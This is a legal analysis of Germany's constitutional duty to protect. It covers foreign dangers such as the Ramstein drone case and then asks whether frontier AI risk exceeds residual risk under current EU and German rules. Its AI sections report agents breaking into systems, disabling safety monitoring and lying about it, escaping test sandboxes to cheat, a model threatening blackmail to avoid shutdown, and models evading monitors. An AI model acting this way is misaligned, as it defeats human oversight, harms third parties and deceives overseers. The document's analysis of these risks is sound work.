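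The reasoning is convincing for emissions. Almost every country could use a small share as an excuse, and a government that does nothing at home will struggle to persuade others to act. Every tonne Germany avoids also reduces warming slightly. But Germany does not contribute a share to every danger it faces. If a reactor stands just across the border, no German safety law makes an accident there less likely. Germany can negotiate with its neighbour, hand out iodine tablets and plan evacuations, and the duty can hardly require more than that.

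### Latitude in foreign affairs

Courts rarely tell the government how to negotiate with other states. The leading case is an order of 16 December 1980 on Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, whom the four wartime Allies were holding in Spandau prison in Berlin. Hess wanted the courts to make the federal government do more to secure his release. The Constitutional Court accepted that the government owes protection to Germans in the hands of foreign states, but left it wide discretion over how to provide that protection, because much in foreign relations depends on circumstances beyond Germany's control. The court found it sufficient that the government had already asked for Hess's release on humanitarian grounds.

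Three years later, the Court rejected complaints against the stationing of American nuclear missiles in West Germany. The complainants feared that the missiles would make a Soviet attack more likely. The Court replied that this depended on Soviet decisions, which judges had no legal standards for predicting. In a related case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) state that giving the Bundestag a larger say in foreign policy than the Basic Law provides would encroach on the executive's central powers of decision.

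In its 2010 CERN order, the Bundesverfassungsgericht cited the missile order as authority that the duty arises early where many lives are at stake, and that courts should be restrained in reviewing official risk assessments. A grave danger from abroad may therefore trigger the duty early but still leave a court very little to enforce.

The CERN order left open whether the duty applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. Excluding such dangers entirely seems hard to defend, because the state could then escape the duty by acting through an organisation. But CERN's council normally decides by simple majority, so Germany could not have guaranteed the energy limit that the complainant wanted. At most, the duty could have required Germany to propose the limit and vote for it or, if the danger had been credible, to end its own participation.

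### The Ramstein judgment

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaida. Two of the cleric's nephews sued Germany over the role of Ramstein, an American air base in Rhineland-Palatinate, in such strikes. Crews in the United States steer the drones through a relay station at Ramstein, because the Earth's curvature prevents a single satellite from linking them to the Middle East. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025) recounts that the American forces told the German defence ministry about the planned station in April 2010 and November 2011, and that the ministry replied that it had no objections.

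The administrative court in Cologne dismissed the suit in 2015. The German government assumed that the United States was supporting Yemen's government against a common enemy, and the court considered this reasonable, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). In 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster ordered Germany to ensure that American use of the base for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed this in November 2020. In its view, data passing through Germany did not tie the strikes closely enough to the German state, because the decisions to strike were not made in Germany.

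In 2020 the Constitutional Court's First Senate held, in a case about foreign surveillance, that German authorities must respect defensive rights abroad too. On 15 July 2025 the Second Senate extended this reasoning to protection against another state (2 BvR 508/21). Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, trace the result to the right to life, the Basic Law's commitment to human rights in Article 1(2) and its openness to international law. Together these give Germany a general mandate (*allgemeiner Schutzauftrag*) to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even in cases that reach beyond its borders.

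No individual can sue on the general mandate. It becomes a specific duty, which an individual can invoke, only if two conditions are met:

- The danger must have a sufficient connection to German public authority. This requires a specific German contribution of some weight, which can consist in tolerating something as well as in doing it.
- There must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules of international law that protect life.

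The endangered person's nationality and residence do not matter. The judges answered the worry that this would impose Germany's constitution on others by pointing out that the duty binds only German authorities.

The Court interpreted the first condition fairly generously. It did not require a decision taken on German soil, as the Federal Administrative Court had. The relay station was built for these operations and the government knew about it, and the Court said these circumstances "appear" suited to establishing a special German responsibility. Frau and Brunner treat the condition as met. The Court's wording is more cautious, and osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the Court left Germany's responsibility open.

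The complaint failed on the second condition. A complainant needs weighty indications that systematic violations are a serious concern, not just a possibility. Past violations, reports by human rights organisations and rulings of international courts can count as evidence, but past violations alone do not suffice. The main legal dispute was about whom an army may target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that, in principle, a person must be taking a direct part in hostilities to be targeted. The United States also targets people who belong to an armed group by formal membership or by function, even when they are not fighting. The Court found that the American view was legally defensible and that the German government could reasonably regard it that way.

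The number of civilian deaths did not prove a systematic violation either. Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling* cites a New America Foundation estimate that the drone war in Yemen killed up to 1,800 people, up to 150 of them civilians. The law of war forbids excessive civilian harm, but whether harm is excessive depends on what each attack was meant to achieve, so a total alone cannot establish a violation. This reasoning is legally correct, but complainants can seldom find out what each attack was meant to achieve, because the state that carried out the strikes holds that information.

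Since there was no specific duty, the judges did not have to decide whether Germany would have fulfilled one. The government had obtained an assurance from the United States that activities at the bases complied with applicable law, and it had raised the matter through diplomatic channels. It remains undecided whether these steps would be enough where the danger *is* serious.

Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the Court for deferring to the government's legal views and so missing a chance to make the new mandate effective. The criticism has force. Judges have good reason to defer on how the US government will react to a protest, which they cannot predict, but the meaning of a treaty is a question of law. The Court reasoned that Germany's ability to form alliances is itself a constitutional interest, and that allies may generally trust in the legality of each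 other's conduct. This is a reason not to presume bad faith, but a weaker reason to accept any merely defensible reading of the law when people's lives depend on the correct one.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Gaza

Twelve of the Neubauer complainants lived in Bangladesh and three in Nepal. In 2021 the First Senate said Germany might owe them protection but did not decide whether it did. Any such duty would differ from the one owed to people in Germany, because the German state can cut emissions at home but has no authority to build dykes or resettle villages in Bangladesh. The judges found that Germany had not breached any such duty, because it had joined the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law. The argument about future freedom also failed for these complainants, because German restrictions on emissions will not apply to them.

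The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal had a better case than the Yemenis in one respect. German law governs the power stations and cars that release Germany's emissions, so the state can act without persuading a foreign government. The condition about systematic violations of international law would make little sense for emissions, because the danger does not come from another state's use of force. But German emissions mix with everyone else's, whereas the relay station was a distinct link in each drone operation, so it is uncertain whether the emissions would count as a "specific contribution of some weight". The 2025 judgment calls for an overall assessment of each case and does not settle the question.

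The next case was brought by a Palestinian from Gaza, whose wife and infant daughter Israeli attacks had killed. He challenged German export licences for tank transmissions. The Federal Constitutional Court (2026) found his complaint inadmissible on 3 February 2026. A chamber held that Germany's legal framework for arms exports already fulfilled its general mandate, and accepted that the export rules at issue give third parties no right to sue. The complainant's supporters object in Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) that the chamber treated the existence of laws as evidence of effective protection. They point out that Germany licensed more than €606 million in arms exports to Israel between October 2023 and December 2025.

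Their objection exposes a weakness, because a licensing statute protects nobody if officials misapply it, and only someone with standing can challenge the error in court. Frau and Brunner make the narrower point that the chamber again relied on Germany's ability to form alliances, although Israel is neither a member of NATO nor a treaty ally. It therefore remains unclear whether states outside Germany's alliances receive the same benefit of the doubt as the United States did.

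### AI models developed abroad

If people in Germany use a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) developed by a company in the United States or China, its foreign origin hardly affects the duty. The danger reaches them much as it would from an imported solvent. The state can demand tests, restrict sales and impose liability on anyone who offers the model in Germany. The developer may even have a weaker constitutional defence than a German manufacturer, because Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends fundamental rights only to domestic companies, although the Court has added companies from the rest of the European Union. German firms that rely on the model could still invoke their own rights.

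Frau and Brunner think the general mandate could extend to social media, because users face an overpowering technology company and usually cannot protect themselves. That description fits powerful AI models at least as well, and people who have never used one may be just as exposed. A hospital patient can do little about an attacker abroad who uses a model to break into the hospital's computers. For a claim to succeed, though, the patient would also have to show that the danger is real and that the state's protection falls below the minimum.

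She should not have to meet the Ramstein conditions as well, because the Court designed them for people abroad whom another state endangers. When residents of West Germany complained about American chemical weapons in 1987, the Court applied its ordinary test, although a foreign army controlled the weapons. The Ramstein conditions would fit a complaint by a villager in Yemen that a foreign military runs its targeting software in a data centre on German soil.

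If nobody offers the model in Germany, or if its developer has published it for anyone to copy, market rules address only part of the danger. For the rest, Germany could seek agreements with other states on testing or exchanging warnings, and it could require hospitals and power grids at home to keep working when their software fails. The complainant has a better argument for such preparedness than for diplomacy, because the Hess order justified the government's latitude by Germany's dependence on other states, and Germany can give a hospital a backup system without their consent. Judge Mahrenholz made a similar point about disaster planning in his 1987 dissent. The majority, however, was satisfied with general disaster plans, so the minimum the duty requires could be low.

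A court is very unlikely to order the government to support a particular treaty, such as a worldwide ban on training models above a certain size. Germany could argue for the ban and still fail if the United States or China refused. A court would also have to find that no other policy could provide the required protection, but experts may reasonably prefer inspections, liability or shared safety research. And a government ordered to seek one outcome can offer few concessions in negotiations. The judges saw a similar problem in Schleyer, where a prescribed response would have been predictable to the kidnappers.

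Neubauer does not remove these obstacles. The Court held parliament to a temperature limit that was already in the statute, and did not tell the government which limit to negotiate for. A complainant concerned about AI would have a better chance if the government refused to raise a serious and well-documented danger with other states at all, because she could argue that it had done nothing internationally. Even modest participation in talks on AI safety would probably defeat that argument.

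## Is frontier AI risk more than residual risk?

A German court would probably treat the misuse of frontier AI for a cyber or biological attack as more than a residual risk, because nobody disputes that such attacks can kill, and experts can explain how a model might help. Loss of human control over an AI system is harder to classify. AI agents have already bypassed limits set on them on a small scale, but scientists disagree about whether this could ever cause a catastrophe.

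As of December 2026, no German court or legal scholar appears to have applied the residual-risk test to frontier AI, so any answer has to extend rulings about reactors, phone masts and a particle collider. Those rulings suggest that a court would first ask whether the hazard exists or, if it doesn't yet, whether someone can explain from accepted science how it could arise and cause deaths. The court would then apply Kalkar's sliding scale, under which the graver the harm, the less probable it has to be, and check whether the government had investigated the risk responsibly.

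### A biological attack

Suppose someone with no laboratory training uses an AI model to produce a dangerous virus and releases it in a German city. Some viruses kill and spread, so the hazard is as certain to exist as the radioactivity in a reactor core. Experts dispute the model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a determined person could do with a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI helps novices do biological work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pooled estimate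 was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered the novices, to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists. It is much weaker evidence that uplift is practically excluded, because only about nine people finished the core tasks and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A moderate effect may matter a great deal when a single success is catastrophic. Let *N* be the number of people who try, *p* the chance that one of them succeeds without AI, *u* the uplift and *D* the number of deaths. The expected deaths are

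E = N × p × u × D

If 100 people attempt an attack in a decade, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected death toll is 1,000. An uplift of 1.4 from AI raises it to 1,400, and the top of the uplift range raises it to 2,620. All these figures except the uplift are invented, and laboratory work is only one step towards an attack. Newer models are also far more capable than those in the trial.

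The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that several developers responded to this uncertainty in 2025 by releasing models with additional safeguards, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report adds that it is difficult to tell how far material obstacles still hold novices back.

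The developers' reason closely resembles the CERN order, which requires precautions against a catastrophe that experts cannot fully exclude. The doubt also lies within accepted biology, and researchers can narrow it with a larger trial using better models, so it is the kind of specific gap in knowledge that called for precaution in the Wyhl judgment. But Wyhl applied the Atomic Energy Act, and a complainant who relies on the constitution alone has a weaker position, as the phone mast case showed. She would answer that scientists in 2002 had not established that weak electromagnetic fields harm anyone, whereas nobody doubts that a pandemic would.

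### A cyber attack

The cyber scenario needs less argument because, according to the 2026 Safety Report, criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), by the industry association Bitkom, points to the new cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and argues that Germany is not adequately prepared. If an attacker uses such a model to shut down a hospital's computers, doctors may lose access to patient records and monitoring equipment, and patients may die.

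A hospital attack would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so the sliding scale requires a higher probability before the duty arises. But that probability is much easier to establish, because such attacks do not depend on an ability that models might acquire later. The fact that a criminal makes the final decision does not excuse the state, because under the Brunsbüttel ruling deliberate attacks are not automatically residual risk.

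The Safety Report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. If defenders gain more, hospitals could become safer. That possibility is relevant to whether the state should restrict a model, but it does not make the attacks hypothetical. It could also be a reason for the state to give hospitals the defensive tools first.

The risk of misuse therefore seems to exceed residual risk for both cyber and biological attacks. This conclusion is fairly secure for cyber attacks. Nobody has shown that a model has enabled a biological attack, so there the conclusion depends on how much weight a court gives to developers' inability to rule out uplift. In either case, the state would have to investigate and take suitable precautions, but it could largely choose which ones to take.

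### What has already gone wrong with AI agents

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Fersen's essay on the AI arms race, *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (2026), cites the 2026 Safety Report's finding that today's systems lack the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, although the relevant abilities are advancing.

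More limited failures have occurred. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

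In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

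These incidents give a complainant observations that other people can check, which the CERN complainant lacked. They are still far from a catastrophe. When an agent bypasses a restriction to finish a task, that does not show that it would resist people who tried to stop it, or that it could succeed. The count of 19 also does not give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out.

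Evidence on safeguards is more worrying. Developers supervise agents partly by reading the reasoning that models write down before acting. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and that they are better able to control what it reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. This experiment measured the models' ability to escape, not their inclination to do so. The institute also concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, and a judge in a reactor case would want to know why such an important barrier was getting weaker.

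### What does a 10% estimate mean?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported his personal estimate in *AISN #81* (September 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

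This is about 350 times the 1989 reactor study's figure of 3 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and extinction would be far worse than a reactor accident. But the two numbers measure different kinds of things, so comparing them does not settle the legal question.

Someone who doubted the reactor figure could look for the weak link in the engineers' chains of failures. Hubinger's figure expresses how strongly he expects an outcome that has never occurred and for which there is no comparable record. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements by Science Media Center Germany, the AI safety researcher Thilo Hagendorff calls such numbers false precision and says that no procedure leads to 10%.

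Surveys show how unstable such estimates are. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other respondents were asked about the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in such contests, was 0.38%.

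One could copy the engineers' method by multiplying four probabilities: that AI systems acquire the necessary abilities, that one of them pursues a harmful aim, that the safeguards fail, and that people cannot recover control. Each probability after the first would assume that the earlier steps had happened. If experts can defend anything between 10% and 80% for each step, the result lies between 0.01% and 41%. The calculation shows which steps people disagree about, but a range this wide does little to settle whether the risk is more than residual.

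Hagendorff's criticism that no method supports the 10% estimate applies equally to an estimate of one in a billion, so it does not show that the risk is small. Because Kalkar required no numerical estimate, a complainant would do better to leave out the 10% and rely on the incidents, the monitoring results and a clear account of how one could lead to the next.

### Why catastrophic loss of control may be more than a residual risk

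The complainant's best argument starts from the CERN order, which refers to comprehensible possibilities of catastrophe that scientists discuss. Experts discuss loss of control in the Safety Report, an international assessment that the German government uses. The Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists the previous edition among its sources on AI capabilities and risks. A court could compare the Safety Report with the IPCC's assessments, whose warnings parliament had to take into account under Neubauer. The comparison is imperfect because climate scientists have a physical theory and long measurement records, and because Neubauer based this duty on Article 20a.

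The developers' position also differs sharply from that of CERN, which told the public that its collider was safe. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of powerful models, and OpenAI and Google agreed with him on many points. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, his reasons included an autonomous AI attack on the software platform Hugging Face. He also suggested that a model able to break out of ordinary test environments should need a certificate that it would very probably not use that ability. This resembles reactor licensing, where everyone accepts that the hazard exists and asks whether the operator can contain it.

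Science Media Center Germany notes that the companies may have other motives for their warnings, since dramatic warnings advertise their products and may protect the companies if something goes wrong. A court should therefore not treat the warnings as proof. But the warnings make it hard to dismiss the danger as something outsiders invented, especially when some of the evidence comes from incidents that embarrassed the companies.

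Most importantly, nobody has a safety argument for frontier AI comparable to the one physicists based on dense stars. AI systems much more capable than people have no such natural record, and Fersen observes that researchers have no empirically tested safety architecture for them. Sceptics can argue that the catastrophe is implausible, but they cannot show that the state of science and technology practically excludes it.

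The CERN chamber tolerated residual risk to keep basic research possible, a reason that also fits frontier AI less well. A company that trains a model to sell it also does research, but much of its work is ordinary business. The state can restrict the sale of a product without stopping research in the field.

### Why a court might still call it residual

The government would reply that the hazard, unlike the radioactivity in a reactor core, does not exist yet because current systems lack the necessary abilities. Hubinger's view that current models are low-risk supports this reply. The chain of events also depends on steps that nobody has observed, and the CERN chamber required warnings to rest on premises that science currently regards as secure. Researchers have few such premises about how systems far more capable than today's will behave.

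The state of the literature supports the government's case somewhat. In *AI going rogue?*, a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in Scopus and Web of Science. They describe a fragmented debate with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They also found that many papers describe AI systems in human terms and that few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. In their view, this speculation distracts from regulating harms that AI already causes.

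This criticism would matter in court, because a complainant who relied on such papers might face the objection that defeated the CERN complaint. But the review assesses how well scholars have argued, not how likely the catastrophe is. It covers journal literature, while much of the evidence on agents comes from companies and government institutes. It also appeared online in February 2026, before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. A complainant could accept most of the criticism and still build a case on what agents have done since.

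The government's best protection is the courts' deference to the executive's risk assessment. In October 2026 the government warned of AI dangers but saw no apocalypse for the time being, according to n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026). A court would be reluctant to substitute its own judgement, particularly when experts disagree. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reports that more and more AI developers warn of extinction, while other experts find this exaggerated.

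Deference to the government presupposes, however, that it has assessed the risk adequately, and its position is weaker on this point. In July 2025 members of the Bundestag asked about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The government replied that it had no further information on them. A year later Bitkom complained that the government still lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. Bitkom had reason to stress this gap because it was campaigning for a new security institute, but Hagendorff mentions another sign of it when he says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense.

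The government has also funded research on the subject. It spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethically responsible AI, and it gives five university centres a further €50 million a year, part of which supports such work. The federal research ministry funded the project behind the Karlsruhe review. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the project description, set out plans for a multi-round survey of experts and interviews about the German context. It states that there are no consistent approaches for assessing potential existential risks from AI.

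In the CERN case the Bundesverfassungsgericht warned against stretching the state's duty to exhaust its sources of knowledge so far that it burdens freedom of research. The government may rely on findings from other institutions, so reading the Safety Report and following the incidents might be enough to meet this duty at present. Ignoring a specific finding, such as the UK institute's results on monitoring, would be harder to defend. The Brunsbüttel store lost its permit because of similar gaps in investigation, but there the neighbour had a permit to challenge. General-purpose AI models need no prior approval, so a plaintiff would have no comparable permit to challenge.

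### Should courts resolve doubts in favour of the future?

*In Dubio Pro Futura* (Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter, Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that when the law permits several equally acceptable answers, a court should choose the one most favourable to humanity's long-term interests. The risks it names include unaligned AI, extreme climate change and pandemics. The rule might decide a close case, but the article does not work it out for any particular legal system or discuss residual risk.

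The rule applies only after all other legal rules have failed to narrow a case to one answer. Bublitz and Winter infer that nobody loses a legal entitlement, since each party was entitled only to an acceptable decision. They add that something outside the law must decide such cases anyway, and that humanity's future is a better tiebreaker than a judge's politics or the time of day. They also argue that today's decisions affect future people, who have no vote.

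In a German duty-to-protect case, the rule would rarely come into play. When several levels of protection are defensible, German law already requires judges to leave the choice to the legislature or government, so they have no tie to break by considering the future. The dispute over loss of control is also mainly about facts, and a rule for choosing between legal interpretations would not help a judge decide whether an AI system could escape human control.

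It is also unclear which decision favours the future. Slower development might avert a catastrophe, but it might also delay medicines or leave the most powerful systems to a less careful government. Bublitz and Winter suggest that a council for the future of humanity could advise the courts. This would help with evidence, but the council would face the same disagreement as everyone else. The rule would also seem less neutral to AI developers, because in such cases it would regularly count against the party whose freedom the state restricts.

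The rule could be more useful on legal questions that the Constitutional Court has not settled. One is whether a senate should adopt the CERN chamber's broad statement about catastrophes that experts cannot fully exclude. Another is whether the duty to consider reliable indications of irreversible harm, which the Court developed for the environment, also applies to the right to life. If judges found the arguments evenly balanced, *In Dubio Pro Futura* would favour the more protective answer to both. For now the rule is an academic proposal, so a complainant would need to show that existing law leads to the same result.

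### Where loss of control falls

The limited form of loss of control is not a residual risk. An agent that disables a hospital's systems while pursuing a task would endanger the same patients as a criminal who did so deliberately. In incidents in 2026, agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. Hagendorff considers it much more likely that humans will lose control gradually, through a chain of small incidents, than in a sudden takeover. The state therefore has reason to act on this risk even if it doubts every prediction of extinction.

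The better view is that the warning of a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is serious enough to pass the test the CERN complainant failed. The mechanism can be described, researchers can test some of its early steps, and the people who build the technology share the concern. The state would then have to make every effort to recognise the danger early. A court would probably require no more at present and accept the government's judgement that catastrophe is not imminent, because current systems lack the necessary abilities, according to the leading international assessment. Because these systems change within months, the government would have to recheck that judgement with each new generation of models.

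## Would today's AI rules meet the constitutional minimum?

If frontier AI poses more than a residual risk, the German state has a duty to protect people from it. A complainant would then have to show that the existing protection is too weak, and at present she would probably lose. The European Union has regulated the most capable models since August 2025 and has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Germany has added a supervisory authority and a security institute. This protection is weakest in letting developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but a court would struggle to say what level of safety the constitution requires.

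### The rules in force

The main law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in Germany. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

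For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Anyone may complain to the office about a suspected breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned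 a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main changes, including a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models. The amendment strengthened supervision in one respect by giving the AI Office sole oversight of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

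Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. According to the government's bill, published by the Bundestag, member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, so Germany was almost a year late. The main authority is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates the electricity and telephone networks. Its tasks include supervising certain AI systems in critical infrastructure and receiving complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It does not supervise frontier models, because the AI Act reserves that to the Commission.

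Germany also has a new body to study these models. The National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute to assess risks and examine whether the law is ready for a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The institute had begun work in Berlin by the end of August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Invest in Berlin says it relies on two existing agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security handling cybersecurity. LawAI describes it as a "virtual" institution for now that focuses on advanced models and has no settled legal structure.

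### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but does not specify how far. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that provides the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

The code's safety chapter requires developers to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer normally defines tiers of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer explains in advance which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards, tests the model, and adds a safety margin for error. It may go ahead only if it concludes that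 the risks are acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the AI Office.

So the code regulates how a developer reaches its decision but sets no common limit on risk. This is typical of EU digital law, which *Digitales Risiko* (Klaus 2025) describes as rejecting prior approval by an authority and prescribing how companies organise themselves instead of setting substantive standards. Under German nuclear law, by contrast, an operator needs a permit and must practically exclude serious harm.

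The difference matters when several companies make the same decision. Suppose ten developers each accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year that one of their models causes a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(10 × 10) ≈ 1%

The figures are invented, and developers mostly define their tiers by capability rather than probability. Still, every company could follow the code without anyone having decided whether the total risk is tolerable. Kalkar allowed parliament to leave the level of safety largely to officials, while the code leaves the first decision to the companies that profit from the product. The AI Office can object to that decision, so the level of safety depends heavily on how closely the office checks.

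### Is the protection missing or plainly useless?

A complainant could hardly argue that the state has taken no precautions. Besides the AI Act, German law punishes hacking, controls dangerous pathogens and requires hospitals to secure their computers. The 2021 order on software flaws shows that she would have to explain why each of these laws falls short. In July and August 2026 alone, she would have had to address the Omnibus, the KI-MIG, the AI Office's new powers and the security institute.

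She might do better by pointing to a specific gap, as the successful complainants in the triage case did. For instance, the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, yet an agent can escape during a test. This gap is not clear-cut, because the Commission considers that the duties for systemic-risk models begin with the main training run. A German court would also have to consider who could close the gap. Where EU law fully harmonises a field, the Constitutional Court reviews its application against EU fundamental rights rather than those of the Basic Law. The German minimum therefore matters most for what Germany still decides itself, such as how it equips its authorities and prepares its hospitals.

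The rules are not manifestly unsuitable either. They cover the main dangers, and the Commission can take a model off the market. A recall would do little once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, since nobody can retrieve the copies. But the developer must assess a systemic-risk model before releasing it, when a safeguard could still work. In Neubauer, the Court ruled out relying on adaptation to climate change alone. The AI equivalent might be a law that only helped hospitals recover from attacks and left the models unregulated, and current law does more than that.

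### What goal could a court use?

To find that the rules fall significantly short, a court needs a standard to measure them against. In Neubauer, that standard was climate neutrality, which followed from both a statutory temperature limit and the physics of warming. Neither law nor science provides such a clear standard for AI.

According to the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), the AI Act aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, improve the internal market and support innovation. The safety goal could help a complainant if a regulator ignored safety altogether, but "high" is too vague for a judge to decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

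The standard from Kalkar and the CERN order, that catastrophic harm must be practically excluded, is a better candidate for the gravest risks. It fits a pandemic or a complete loss of control, and it does not require a numerical limit. But it has limited authority as a constitutional minimum, because the Court took it from a statute in Kalkar and accepted much less in Neubauer. It also does not fit attacks on hospitals. Criminals already carry these out, so nobody can practically exclude them, and the realistic goal is to keep essential systems working so that patients survive.

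Even if a court adopted the standard, it would have to determine whether the rules meet it. The small enforcement staff reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) is an understandable worry, but it is weak evidence that the rules fall short. The complainant would need to show what the staff had missed. Her best evidence would be an independent test showing that a model exceeded its developer's own limit, yet stayed on sale while the authorities did nothing. Repeated failures to report serious incidents would also help her case, as would proof that the authorities cannot check what developers tell them.

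Some evidence of this kind exists. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to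 be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

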